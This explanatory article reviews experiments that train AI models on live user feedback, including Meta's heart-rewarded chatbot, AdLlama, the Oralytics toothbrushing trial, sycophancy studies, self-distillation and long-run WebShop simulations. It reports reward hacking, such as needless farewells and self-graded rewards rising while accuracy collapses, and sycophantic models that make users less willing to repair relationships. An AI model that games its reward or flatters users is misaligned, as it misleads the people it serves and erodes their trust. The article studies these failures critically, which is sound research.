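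Replaying a log assumes that each visitor's reaction doesn't depend on what the algorithm showed earlier, so it can't detect readers getting tired of celebrity news after a week of it.

Google's researchers tested their REINFORCE recommender on live YouTube users and published the work in 2018 and 2019. YouTube shows several videos at once, so they changed the update to account for the chance that a video appears anywhere in the set. This raised viewing time by a little under 1%, an effect that is easy to distinguish from chance at YouTube's scale. However, an hour that someone later regrets adds as much viewing time as an hour spent learning a useful skill.

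### Hearts for Meta's chatbot

Users of Meta's chatbot rarely leave hearts, but Han and colleagues chose them as a reward, partly because they best predicted whether new users would stay. A heart ratio ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of using the chatbot in the second week. The same difference was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

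This is only a correlation, since people who already like the chatbot probably leave more hearts and also come back more. It is also weak. If the ratio counts hearts per message, raising it by about a quarter from the usual 0.1% adds less than 0.03 percentage points, which would predict about a 0.02% increase in the odds of returning.

The team next checked whether its reward model could predict live behaviour. It used the model to score answers to the same 10,000 prompts from ten versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on hearts. It then compared the average scores with the changes in heart rate that earlier A/B tests had found. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Before releasing a new version, Meta could therefore predict fairly well whether it would earn fewer hearts. The reward model was much worse at telling factual answers from non-factual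 ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

For the main experiment, Han and colleagues started with a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. It wrote four answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and training made such answers more probable, subject to a KL penalty. The researchers trained three versions, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

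| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness and safety figures come from fixed sets of test prompts, not from users. Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the scores have no natural zero. Under the reward model's formula, a gap of 0.25 between two answers means that an expert would prefer the higher-scoring one about 56% of the time. The loss of helpfulness is therefore modest, but it occurred while hearts increased.

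At the usual rate, a million prompts produce only about 1,000 hearts. The gain of 9.7% is therefore about 97 extra hearts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. For the gain of 28%, the interval is 19% to 37%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues calculated them as if every prompt were independent. Meta had randomised users rather than prompts, and one user can leave dozens of hearts. With a stricter calculation, the interval for the 28% gain would probably still exclude zero, but the interval for the 9.7% gain might not.

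The answers changed most visibly in tone. They became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The version with the highest weight on hearts also learned to say goodbye for no reason, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In one conversation, a user repeatedly typed gibberish and the model kept replying with farewells. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

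Users often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned this association, and training then increased farewells as if they caused hearts. The extra farewells appeared in about 2% of messages, so even if each one doubled the chance of a heart, total hearts would rise by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone.

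That makes the result harder to judge. A needless goodbye is plainly a fault, but some people may be better off with a warmer chatbot, especially when they are unhappy. Others may want practical help and get encouragement instead. Counting hearts can't distinguish these two cases. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer already scores highly for helpfulness, which should at least discourage needless goodbyes.

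### Advertisements that more people click on

Meta ran a longer test on a tool that rewrites advertisements. An advertiser writes an ad, a language model offers alternatives, and the advertiser chooses which ones to use. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained the model on clicks.

The data came from advertisers who had tried several human-written texts with the same picture and the same target audience. If one text got more clicks per view than another, the pair became a training example. The reward model was trained on about seven million pairs, and each text had at least 2,000 views. On new pairs, the model picked the text with more clicks per view only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

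Meta then used PPO to train a model with seven billion weights, subtracting KL and length penalties from the reward. The reward model's scores kept rising during training, but after a certain point the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. The team chose a checkpoint from before that point, using a small number of human judgements and a second reward model trained on different data.

The A/B test ran for ten weeks, from February 16 to April 25, 2024. Meta randomly gave 34,849 advertisers in the United States either the new model, AdLlama, or one that had only learned to imitate good examples. The advertisers created about 640,000 variations in total. The click rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at roughly 3.3% of views compared with 3.1%. The 95% confidence interval is less than 1% to about 13%, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created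 18.5% more variations, an average of 19.9 instead of 16.8, although they didn't create more advertisements.

It is impressive that such a weak reward model improved live results. A slight preference for better wording can add up when training applies it to many texts. But better wording may not explain the whole gain. Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing variations more often, so an advertiser who supplies more variations gives it more to choose from. AdLlama may have raised the click rate partly by offering texts that advertisers were more willing to use.

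Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, which are rarer and therefore noisier. Advertisers can at least check whether their sales rise, but the people who click have no such protection. An exaggerated promise may well attract more clicks than an accurate description, and the test didn't measure whether readers found what they had expected.

Meta also trained AdLlama in a single round on old data from human-written advertisements, and didn't feed the clicks on AdLlama's own texts back into the model during the test. The result is good evidence that rewards based on live users' behaviour can improve how a model performs with live users, but Meta didn't test the effect of many rounds of training.

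### Toothbrushing prompts in a clinical trial

Oralytics is a phone app that encourages people to brush their teeth. Researchers at Harvard, UCLA and other universities developed it and tested it on patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles between September 2023 and July 2024. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the app learned during the trial.

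Each of the 79 participants received an electric toothbrush with sensors and stayed in the trial for 70 days. Twice a day, an algorithm decided whether to send a prompt before the person's usual brushing time. The reward was based on how well the person then brushed, with an adjustment for the likely effect of the prompt on later days. (Too many prompts can teach people to ignore them.)

The algorithm was a contextual bandit with a linear model. Its inputs were the time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts and whether the person had opened the app the day before. Every Sunday, it updated its estimates with data from all participants, because 140 decisions per person were too few to learn much about anyone individually.

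Oralytics explored using Thompson sampling, which sends a prompt with a probability equal to the estimated chance that the prompt will help. If the estimated benefit is two seconds of good brushing, with a standard error of two seconds, the chance that the true benefit is above zero is about 84%, so the algorithm would send a prompt about 84% of the time. As evidence accumulates, the probability moves towards 0 or 1. Oralytics used a smoother version of this rule and kept the probabilities within fixed limits.

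This is a micro-randomised trial because it randomises every decision, not just every person. Its public registration, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, lists a single group of participants. The researchers can compare occasions when a person received a prompt with similar occasions when the same person didn't. But no second group followed a fixed rule, so they can't directly show that learning did better than, say, sending a prompt every evening.

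The Oralytics team also had to keep the inputs, the reward and the update formula fixed during the trial, though the weights could change every week. The team had registered its algorithm in advance, and improvised changes would have made the trial hard for others to repeat. Cursor, by contrast, could change Composer's reward when the agent began asking too many questions.

The team therefore planned its responses to breakdowns before the trial started. Each morning, the system prepared a schedule for all of a participant's remaining days, so that the phone could keep using the latest schedule if the server failed. If the system couldn't build a schedule, it decided by the equivalent of a coin flip. It stored faulty data but left them out of the updates. The trial needed all three fallbacks. The learning service went down twice, for two days each time, with 23 people taking part during the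 first outage and 24 during the second.

In *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report one fault that the automatic checks missed. Early in the trial, staff noticed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The learning algorithm was working correctly, but another program hadn't waited for all the schedules to arrive and had sent some participants blank ones. The team fixed the problem on the next business day. If staff hadn't noticed it, the system could have gone on learning from participants who were receiving no prompts.

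### Did the toothbrushing algorithm learn anything?

A learning algorithm's estimates always change, even when there is nothing to learn. To find out which changes were meaningful, Trella and colleagues built a simulator from the data of 72 participants (an engineering fault had spoiled the data of the other seven). For each of 16 situations, they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts set to have no benefit in that situation. If the estimates from the real trial looked like those from the simulations, chance could explain them.

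The algorithm clearly learned that prompts helped in the evening when a person had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. It also clearly learned that morning prompts didn't help people who already brushed almost ideally and used the app. In a third situation, a morning after a week of poor brushing and several prompts, the estimated benefit rose steadily through the real trial. Simulations in which prompts had no benefit produced much the same pattern, so the rise is weak evidence that prompts helped in that situation.

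Few commercial reports include a check like this, although a rising curve of estimated benefit is easy to mistake for learning and the check needs only computing time once a simulator exists. However, the check depends on the simulator being realistic, and it shows only that the algorithm learned about prompts, not that participants' teeth were healthier. Trella and colleagues left the main health results to a separate analysis.

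*Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) later found a serious weakness in the timing of the prompts. The algorithm was learning whether to send a prompt, but the prompts went out at fixed times that participants had given before the trial. In 47.6% of the 1,808 half-days in which a participant both received a prompt and brushed, the brushing came first. The reward for those prompts largely measured brushing that they couldn't have influenced, which must have made it harder to learn when prompts work.

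In a second trial, the researchers have reversed this arrangement. A coin flip decides whether to send a prompt, and a linear model learns each person's brushing times and chooses when to send it. Among the first 20 people to finish, brushing followed within three hours of the chosen time in 58.8% of half-days, compared with 48.8% for the times participants had supplied. This comparison isn't randomised, because the researchers calculated both figures from the same people's brushing. If a prompt leads someone to brush soon afterwards, it makes the learned time look more accurate than it was. Better timing also doesn't guarantee better brushing. The complete trial should provide stronger evidence. It will enrol 230 people, give the coaching to only one of two groups and run until September 2027, according to *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*,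 Tundra Space's copy of the trial's registration.

Oralytics has a great advantage over Meta's chatbot because its reward comes from sensors in a toothbrush, so the algorithm can't raise it by making people feel good about their brushing. Most conversations with an AI model offer no comparable measurement, so a company has to rely on what users think of the answers.

### Do people approve of the advice that helps them?

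*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with quarrels between people. The researchers first measured how often 11 leading AI models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, and found that the models did so 49% more often than humans. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

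The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI model for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic model or one that challenged them. Afterwards, the participants answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

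In the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point (25%) more "in the right" than the others did, and half a point (10%) less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, where sycophantic replies reduced willingness to repair the relationship by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsement.

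Yet participants rated the sycophantic answers as 9% to 15% better. They also trusted the sycophantic model more, and in the live experiment they were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. So for this kind of question, training on approval would work against at least one plausible measure of benefit.

Obvious remedies for sycophancy didn't work. A neutral, machine-like style had no significant effect on how much the replies changed people's judgements. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had. People rated the supposed AI lower, but its replies influenced them just as much. Some participants described sycophantic models as "objective" or "honest". Developers therefore can't expect users to notice flattery and rate it lower.

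Every participant in these experiments received either endorsement or criticism. Without a group that received neutral advice or none, the results can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues did try neutral replies, but found that people often interpreted them as agreement.

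It is also debatable whether a greater willingness to apologise is always a benefit. A crowd had judged the person to be in the wrong in the imagined conflicts, but in the live conversations the model had only one side of the story, and some participants may have been right. The researchers asked people immediately afterwards what they intended to do, and did not measure whether their relationships improved. They also studied only a single conversation, and a user who loses a friend after following flattering advice might trust the model less next time, although many people would never connect the two.

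The experiments also didn't train a model on the ratings, so they show the incentive the ratings create but not what training on them would produce. Nor do they show that approval is misleading on every topic. It may be more reliable when people ask why their printer doesn't work, because they mostly want it fixed, than when they ask about a quarrel, where they usually want to be right.

### What an A/B test leaves out

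An A/B test reliably shows a version's average effect on what the company measured during the test. Adding users only makes that estimate more precise. With ten times as many users, Meta would have known the gain in hearts more precisely, but not whether people received better advice. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o did well in an A/B test before its release.

Short tests also favour changes that please people at first. A user may enjoy a chatbot's new cheerfulness for a week and find it tiresome after a month, or may follow its advice and discover a year later that it was wrong. Companies can keep a small random group on the old version for much longer, but that group misses any real improvements, and companies that update the model every few hours can't wait for the results before each update.

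Detecting rare harms requires very large tests. Suppose a serious harm normally affects one user in 10,000 and a new version doubles the rate. By the rule of thumb used earlier for ratings, a company would need about 235,000 users in each group to have a good chance of detecting the change. It would also need a way to tell when the harm had occurred, which a count of hearts or clicks doesn't provide.

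Frequent updates bring the opposite risk of seeing improvements that don't exist. If a company tests 20 checkpoints that are no different from the current model, and treats any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time as real, it can expect one false alarm on average. About half of false alarms will look like improvements. The published gains of released versions tend to be somewhat too high because the company chose those versions for doing well in the tests.

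Users in the two groups can also affect one another. Advertisers on Facebook compete for the same readers, so those with AdLlama may have taken some of their extra clicks from those with the older model. In that case, giving AdLlama to everyone would raise total clicks by less than 6.7%.

When a model keeps learning, an ordinary A/B test compares two of its checkpoints but does not evaluate the training process that will produce later ones. Each checkpoint could beat the previous one in a fair test of user approval while the model became steadily more flattering. To test the process, a company would have to divide users at random into groups, train a separate model on each group's feedback and compare the groups after many months, using a measure not used in training. None of the tests described here did this.

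## Laboratory experiments: learning from what users say next

A company that relies on users' ratings gets little feedback, because few users rate answers. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 programmers at Google who used its internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The programmers rated only about 200 answers in roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. A language model that classified the tone of their next messages detected satisfaction or annoyance in about 8% of turns, and annoyance was about seven times as common as satisfaction.

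Users can show that a response lacked something without sounding annoyed, for example by asking for labels on a chart's axes. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, counted such requests as feedback, along with rephrased questions and outright corrections. By that definition, more than half of users' later messages in long conversations contained feedback, most of it negative.

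### Scores and corrections

Researchers can use a user's reply as a score or as a correction. "That's wrong" can only be used as a score, but "The invoice should be dated 3 May" also specifies what to change. That information is lost if researchers reduce the reply to a score of −1.

*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) uses scores that the model itself produces by classifying the user's next message as positive, neutral or negative. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) tried cruder scores, such as whether the user replied at all. Of the signals it compared, that one led to the highest share of controversial messages, possibly because provocative messages get more replies. A score that combined signs of joy with the length of the reply reduced the share of controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

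Corrections need a different kind of training. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a model uses the user's follow-up to rewrite its unsatisfactory answer, and the rewrite serves as a better training target. The instructions for rewriting require the model to follow safety guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise.

Liu and colleagues tested both approaches on logs of real conversations, with mixed results. When they used KTO to encourage answers that had received positive replies and discourage the others, one older model, Mistral-7B, generally improved. Another, Vicuna-7B, scored lower on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. One problem was that some users had talked the model into answering harmful requests and then thanked it for complying.

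For the corrective approach, the researchers used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to replace answers that users had complained about. It was given either the complaint or only the original question. They then trained the two older models on 20,000 of these replacements. With conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs, Vicuna scored 6.9 out of 10 on short test questions when GPT-4o-mini had been given the complaints and 6.4 when it hadn't. On WildBench, Vicuna scored 23.4 with the complaints and 28.0 without them, compared with 26.0 before training. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to infer unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

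### Self-distillation: which words did the reply count against?

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) keep the original answer and use the user's reply to estimate which of its tokens were poor choices, whereas rewriting the answer would also replace the parts that were fine. Their method uses self-distillation. Distillation normally trains one model, the student, to match the predictions of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, the same model is both student and teacher, but the teacher sees extra information, in this case the user's reply.

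After the user replies, software adds the reply to the original prompt, labels it as a future message and tells the model to use it as guidance. The model doesn't write a new answer. It calculates how probable each token of its old answer would have been with the reply in view. If c is the original context, o is the user's reply and y_i is the answer's i-th token, the advantage of that token is

A_i = log π_θ(y_i | c, o, y_<i) − log π_θ(y_i | c, y_<i)

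where y_<i stands for the tokens before it. A token that the reply makes more probable has a positive advantage, and one that it makes less probable has a negative advantage. Training then uses the ordinary policy gradient, with a separate advantage for each token.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." The user complains about the extra words. Some invented probabilities show what happens next:

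| Token | Probability before the reply | Probability with the reply in view | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| , (comma) | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.63 | −0.11 |

The comma receives most of the penalty because the answer should have ended before it. After the comma, "water" is a likely continuation with or without the complaint. The update makes the model more likely to stop after YES and barely changes the probability of YES itself. A thumbs-down would have made every token less probable, including the correct YES.

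Kleine Buening and colleagues show that these updates, on average, reduce the KL divergence between the model's predictions without the reply and its predictions with it. They also offer a proof that, under idealised assumptions, the method increases the reward that the user privately assigns to answers. But the proof assumes that the model is a perfect Bayesian reasoner. A complaint about wordiness is evidence that the answer was wordy, so such a reasoner would assign a higher probability to a wordy answer after seeing the complaint. The method works because the model treats the complaint as an instruction instead. The experiments therefore support the method better than the proof does.

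The method can also treat a new request as a complaint. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks for a short, friendly email and then for a formal version. Words such as "Hey" and "Quick" receive large negative advantages, although they suited the first request. This is useful if the user always wants formal emails, but training a shared model this way could make friendly emails stiffer for everyone.

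Flattery is a harder problem, because self-distillation can turn a model's tendency to give in to objections into a tendency to agree from the start. Suppose the user with the business plan replies to criticism with "I think you're being unfair, the plan is strong." If the model would back down after reading this, the critical words get negative advantages, and training makes the model less likely to criticize the plan in the first place. Training changes little if the model would stand by its criticism.

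### Training on 14,000 conversations

The main experiment used WildFeedback, a selection of about 3% of WildChat's conversations, chosen because they contained signs of feedback. About 14,000 of them included at least one follow-up from the user. They supplied around 50,000 sets of context, answer and reply. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on these data and compared their scores before and after:

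| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Hard coding and maths | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

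In AlpacaEval, another language model compares each answer with a reference answer, and the score corrects for answer length. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit. Language models also judge answers to the coding, maths and writing prompts. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

The largest gain, 8.2 points for Qwen3-4B on AlpacaEval, came with a loss of 1.2 points on hard coding and maths prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models are worse at using the information in a reply. Qwen3-8B improved on everything. The Olmo models hardly changed on most tests, and some of their gains are too small to mean much. For example, a rise of 0.2 points on IFEval, which has about 540 prompts, corresponds to a single prompt.

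Qwen3-8B improved less when trained on a random sample of WildChat of the same size, gaining 1.4 points on AlpacaEval instead of 2.6 and losing 0.6 points on hard coding and maths. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the improvements didn't come from copying those answers. A run with users' replies shuffled between conversations would be a stronger check that the replies themselves caused the improvements.

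GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written all the logged answers, so the data were off-policy. The researchers couldn't correct for this with importance weights because they didn't have the probabilities those models had assigned to their answers. The experiment shows that real users' replies contain usable information, but not what happens when a model trains on replies to its own answers, changes, and then receives different replies.

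### Adapting to one person

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested that loop with simulated users. Qwen3-4B summarised forum posts for a user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly text. Qwen3-8B played the user and also judged the results. After 50 interactions, the judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200 interactions, more than 95%. When the user's taste switched to its opposite after 250 interactions, the model adapted to the new taste.

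These win rates measure only style, because the judge was instructed to ignore factual correctness. In some cases, the untrained model did about as well when its prompt described the user's preferences. If somebody can write a preference down in a sentence, saving it as a note would take much less compute than training.

Training may have a greater advantage when users can't easily describe what they want. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) repeated self-distillation on three newer models, which beat their untrained versions in 84.5% to 89% of comparisons with simulated users. The paper also tested whether a model could use a person's earlier flight choices to predict their next one. The largest model was right 41.7% of the time before training and 74.4% after self-distillation.

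Hwang and colleagues object that training on raw histories leaves it unclear which preferences the model has learned. In their version, the model first writes guesses about the user, each with a confidence from 1 to 5, and revises them as evidence arrives. Adding the guesses to the context without training raised the flight score only to 46.8%, while training with them raised it to 76.0%. Since the training data covered 624 users, the model probably learned how to interpret choices in general, which it couldn't learn from a note about one traveller.

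### OpenClaw-RL: adding hints to scores

OpenClaw-RL trains the model behind a personal agent while people use it. The agent runs on the user's own device, and three separate programs answer users, judge their reactions and update the model's weights.

The judge, another language model, looks at each answer together with the user's reply or the result of a command. It votes +1, 0 or −1, and if it votes several times, the majority decides. Each request has only one answer, so the vote itself serves as the advantage. The judge is told to vote −1 if the user asks for changes and +1 if the user says thanks or just moves on, so a wrong answer is rewarded when the user believes it and moves on.

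If the reply contains a useful correction, the judge also writes a hint of one to three sentences. For example, a complaint that the agent should have read a file first might become "Read the file before answering." The same model then calculates its token probabilities with the hint in the prompt, much as in self-distillation. Condensing the information seems to matter. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) found that showing the teacher a complete successful attempt could leave the student worse than before training, because the teacher favoured copying the attempt over making the right decision at each step.

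The trainer minimises a combined loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what training wants:

L = w₁ L_score + w₂ L_hint

Both weights are 1 in the experiments. L_score is PPO's clipped objective with the vote as the advantage. L_hint compares the probabilities with and without the hint for the model's four most likely tokens at each position. It limits each difference in log-probability to between −1 and +1, so the comma in the water example would count as −1 instead of −2.48. A reply without a correction contributes only a score.

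Wang and colleagues tested the system with three simulated users working on school mathematics problems. A student wanted answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The researchers counted how many sessions passed before the model met a user's preference in its first response three times in a row. The averages from five runs were:

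| Method | Three users share a model | Separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (memory system) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (memory system) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Scores and hints worked better together than either did alone. Scores are available more often, and hints carry more detail. But the hints had to be good. In a test with a larger model, choosing at random among three candidate hints took 16.1 sessions, slightly worse than using no hints. Choosing the hint that best fitted what the model was already likely to write took about 12.5.

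When each user had a separate model, training was no faster on average than using memory, and the student needed 19.2 sessions with training but only 13.4 with the memory system Mem0. Training was clearly faster when three users shared a model, but that model also received three users' data. The set-up used eight of the powerful chips that run AI models.

An earlier version of the experiment used a different measure. According to The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*, the student's score rose from 0.17 to 0.76 after eight training steps with both signals, but only to 0.25 with either signal alone. Hints alone reached 0.72 after 16 steps. Combining the signals worked best in both versions, but the later version gives much less reason to rely on hints alone.

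The tests of success were also superficial. Grading counted as too brief if it was under 100 tokens, and a comment counted as friendly if it included phrases such as "well done". In one published example, the comment before training was "Correct answer: 189 hours." After training, it was a long paragraph of praise with emojis, including "Brilliant work!" This counted as an improvement because the simulated teacher had asked for warmth, but nobody measured whether such comments would help a student learn.

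### Online Experiential Learning: lessons from a game

Online Experiential Learning, the Microsoft method that trains a model's own written lessons into its weights, uses messages from a game instead of user replies. A message might report, for example, that a move hit a wall. The model has to work out the game's rules.

In Sokoban, a game about pushing a box to a target, a model with four billion weights succeeded 7.5% of the time at first. Putting transcripts of earlier games in its context raised its success rate to 10.9%, and using written lessons instead raised it to 18.2%. Training the model on the lessons raised the rate to 21.4%, but training it on the raw transcripts left it at 7.8%. In Frozen Lake, where the player must avoid holes in the ice, a smaller model went from 7.3% to 31.1% after training on its own lessons. Training on a larger model's lessons raised its rate only to 22.7%,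 perhaps because they described strategies the smaller model couldn't carry out.

Dong and colleagues also found that training on the model's own answers largely preserved its ability to follow unrelated instructions, while training on answers the teacher wrote with the lessons in view eroded it. This supports keeping data on-policy, but the experiment involved no human users, whose feedback can be wrong. In a game, the feedback on whether a move worked is always correct.

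### Echo: learning from the code people keep

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Tencent, describes a method that learns from what users do instead of what they say. The team tested it on a tool that completes code as programmers type. For example, the tool might suggest "total = price", and the programmer might change this to "total = price × quantity". Software records the code before and after the cursor, then waits until the programmer moves elsewhere or changes the surrounding code. Whatever code is then between the two recorded parts, here "total = price × quantity", becomes the correct answer for training. Other language models trim this answer to a reasonable length and filter out bad examples.

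Echo has a correct answer to imitate, so instead of reinforcement learning it uses supervised fine-tuning, which makes that answer more probable. It also learns when to suggest nothing, from examples whose correct answer is empty. With 50,000 examples, one empty example for every ten with code worked best, and a larger share made the model suggest code too rarely.

Over five months at Tencent Cloud, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company it rose from 25.01% to 37.55%, so the model hadn't just learned the habits of Tencent's staff. The share of all code that came from the model rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3% inside the company, so the new model was probably making fewer or shorter suggestions, as Cursor's Tab did after its retraining.

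The Tencent team kept changing its data processing during those months, and it doesn't report randomly assigning users to the old and new models for the main comparison. The results come from real work and are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than an A/B test would provide. The team also acknowledges that the code a programmer leaves in place may be a quick hack, which Echo would teach the model to write for others.

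### Real people, old logs and simulated users

The four methods differ in where the training signal comes from and whose behaviour the researchers observed:

| Method | Source of the signal | Reward model | Users in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation from user interactions | The user's next message | None | Real people in old logs; simulated users for personalisation |
| OpenClaw-RL | The user's reply or a command's result | A language model acts as judge | Simulated |
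| Online Experiential Learning | Messages from a game | None | None |
| Echo | The code that the user keeps | None, but other models edit and filter the data | Real programmers |

Training without a reward model leaves one less thing to exploit, but users still make mistakes. Nam and colleagues point out that a programmer may be frustrated by a correct answer or satisfied with a subtly wrong one. A method that uses the user's whole reply learns more about what the user wanted, but nothing about errors the user missed.

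Simulated users are easier to learn from than real ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues instructed theirs to comment briefly on the preferences being tested and on nothing else, so every reply was relevant. Real users change the subject, and many never reply. About 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations in WildFeedback ended after the first answer. Some of those people presumably had what they needed and others had given up, but a method that learns from the next message can't learn from either group.

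## Long-run experiments: what many rounds of updating do

Most of the experiments described so far trained a model once, or for a few hundred interactions. In a service that keeps learning, each update changes the model that produces the data for the next update, so small mistakes can build up. Kongsilp, whose system trains a small adapter every night on the day's accepted work, studied this process in 127 simulated runs of up to a year.

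### A year of nightly updates

In most of the runs, which Kongsilp calls lives, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights works as a shopping assistant in WebShop, a simulated online store. It gets 30 requests a day, such as one for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. It searches and clicks until it buys something or uses up its 15 steps. A simulated user then reacts, and a judge decides whether the model should learn from the attempt. The model is scored from 0 to 100 on an exam of 50 tasks never used for training.

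At night, supervised fine-tuning makes the accepted attempts more probable. With most of the judges, the model also gets one retry after a rejected attempt. If the judge accepts the retry, DPO raises its probability relative to that of the first attempt. This procedure is closely related to reinforcement learning, because REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for accepted attempts and 0 for all others would also make the accepted attempts more probable and ignore the rest.

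Kongsilp compared five judges:

| Judge | Basis for accepting an attempt | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | WebShop's own score for the purchase | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The type of reaction the user gave, read without error | 42 |
| Self | The model's review of its own attempt | 27 |
| Self with the user's words | The same review, plus what the user wrote | 23 |
| Reaction reader | A separate small model's reading of the user's reaction | 40 |

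A model that never learned scored 14. (The figure for the reaction reader comes from a separate experiment with the same kind of user.)

Models that judged themselves averaged 55 after a week, or 45 if they also saw the user's words, but they lost most of the gain over the next week. In separate runs, five other models judged themselves for a year while also seeing the user's words. They peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to their starting score of 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5, with three of them at 0. The one model that learned from true outcomes for a year finished at 61. Other adapter designs, including some that froze earlier learning, didn't prevent the self-judging models' decline.

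The scores mostly measure whether the model completes a purchase. Before training, it bought something in only 19% of the exam tasks. Two weeks of learning from true outcomes raised this to 99%, but the purchases matched the requests no better than before. When a run collapsed, the model had almost stopped buying. The experiment shows how a model can gain and lose one simple behavior, and the results may not apply to subtler skills.

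A model that grades itself can also raise its reward without improving. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded a model for each answer that matched its own most common answer to the same question. After the model's accuracy peaked, its reward suddenly jumped while its accuracy on new questions collapsed. The model had learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were correct.

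### Polite reactions to failure

The reaction reader avoids self-grading because its weights stay fixed while the assistant learns. Its first version worked fairly well with simulated users who reacted plainly to each purchase. Kongsilp then made the simulated users behave more like people. Some complained politely, gave vague replies or thanked the assistant for trying.

A second version of the reader, trained on a wider range of reactions, wrongly scored some of this politeness as approval. In one case the assistant bought nothing, and the user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader gave the attempt the highest score. Three of the five models were trained on one to three such failures on the first night, fell to a score of 3 or less the next day and never recovered. The other two reached 55 and 57.

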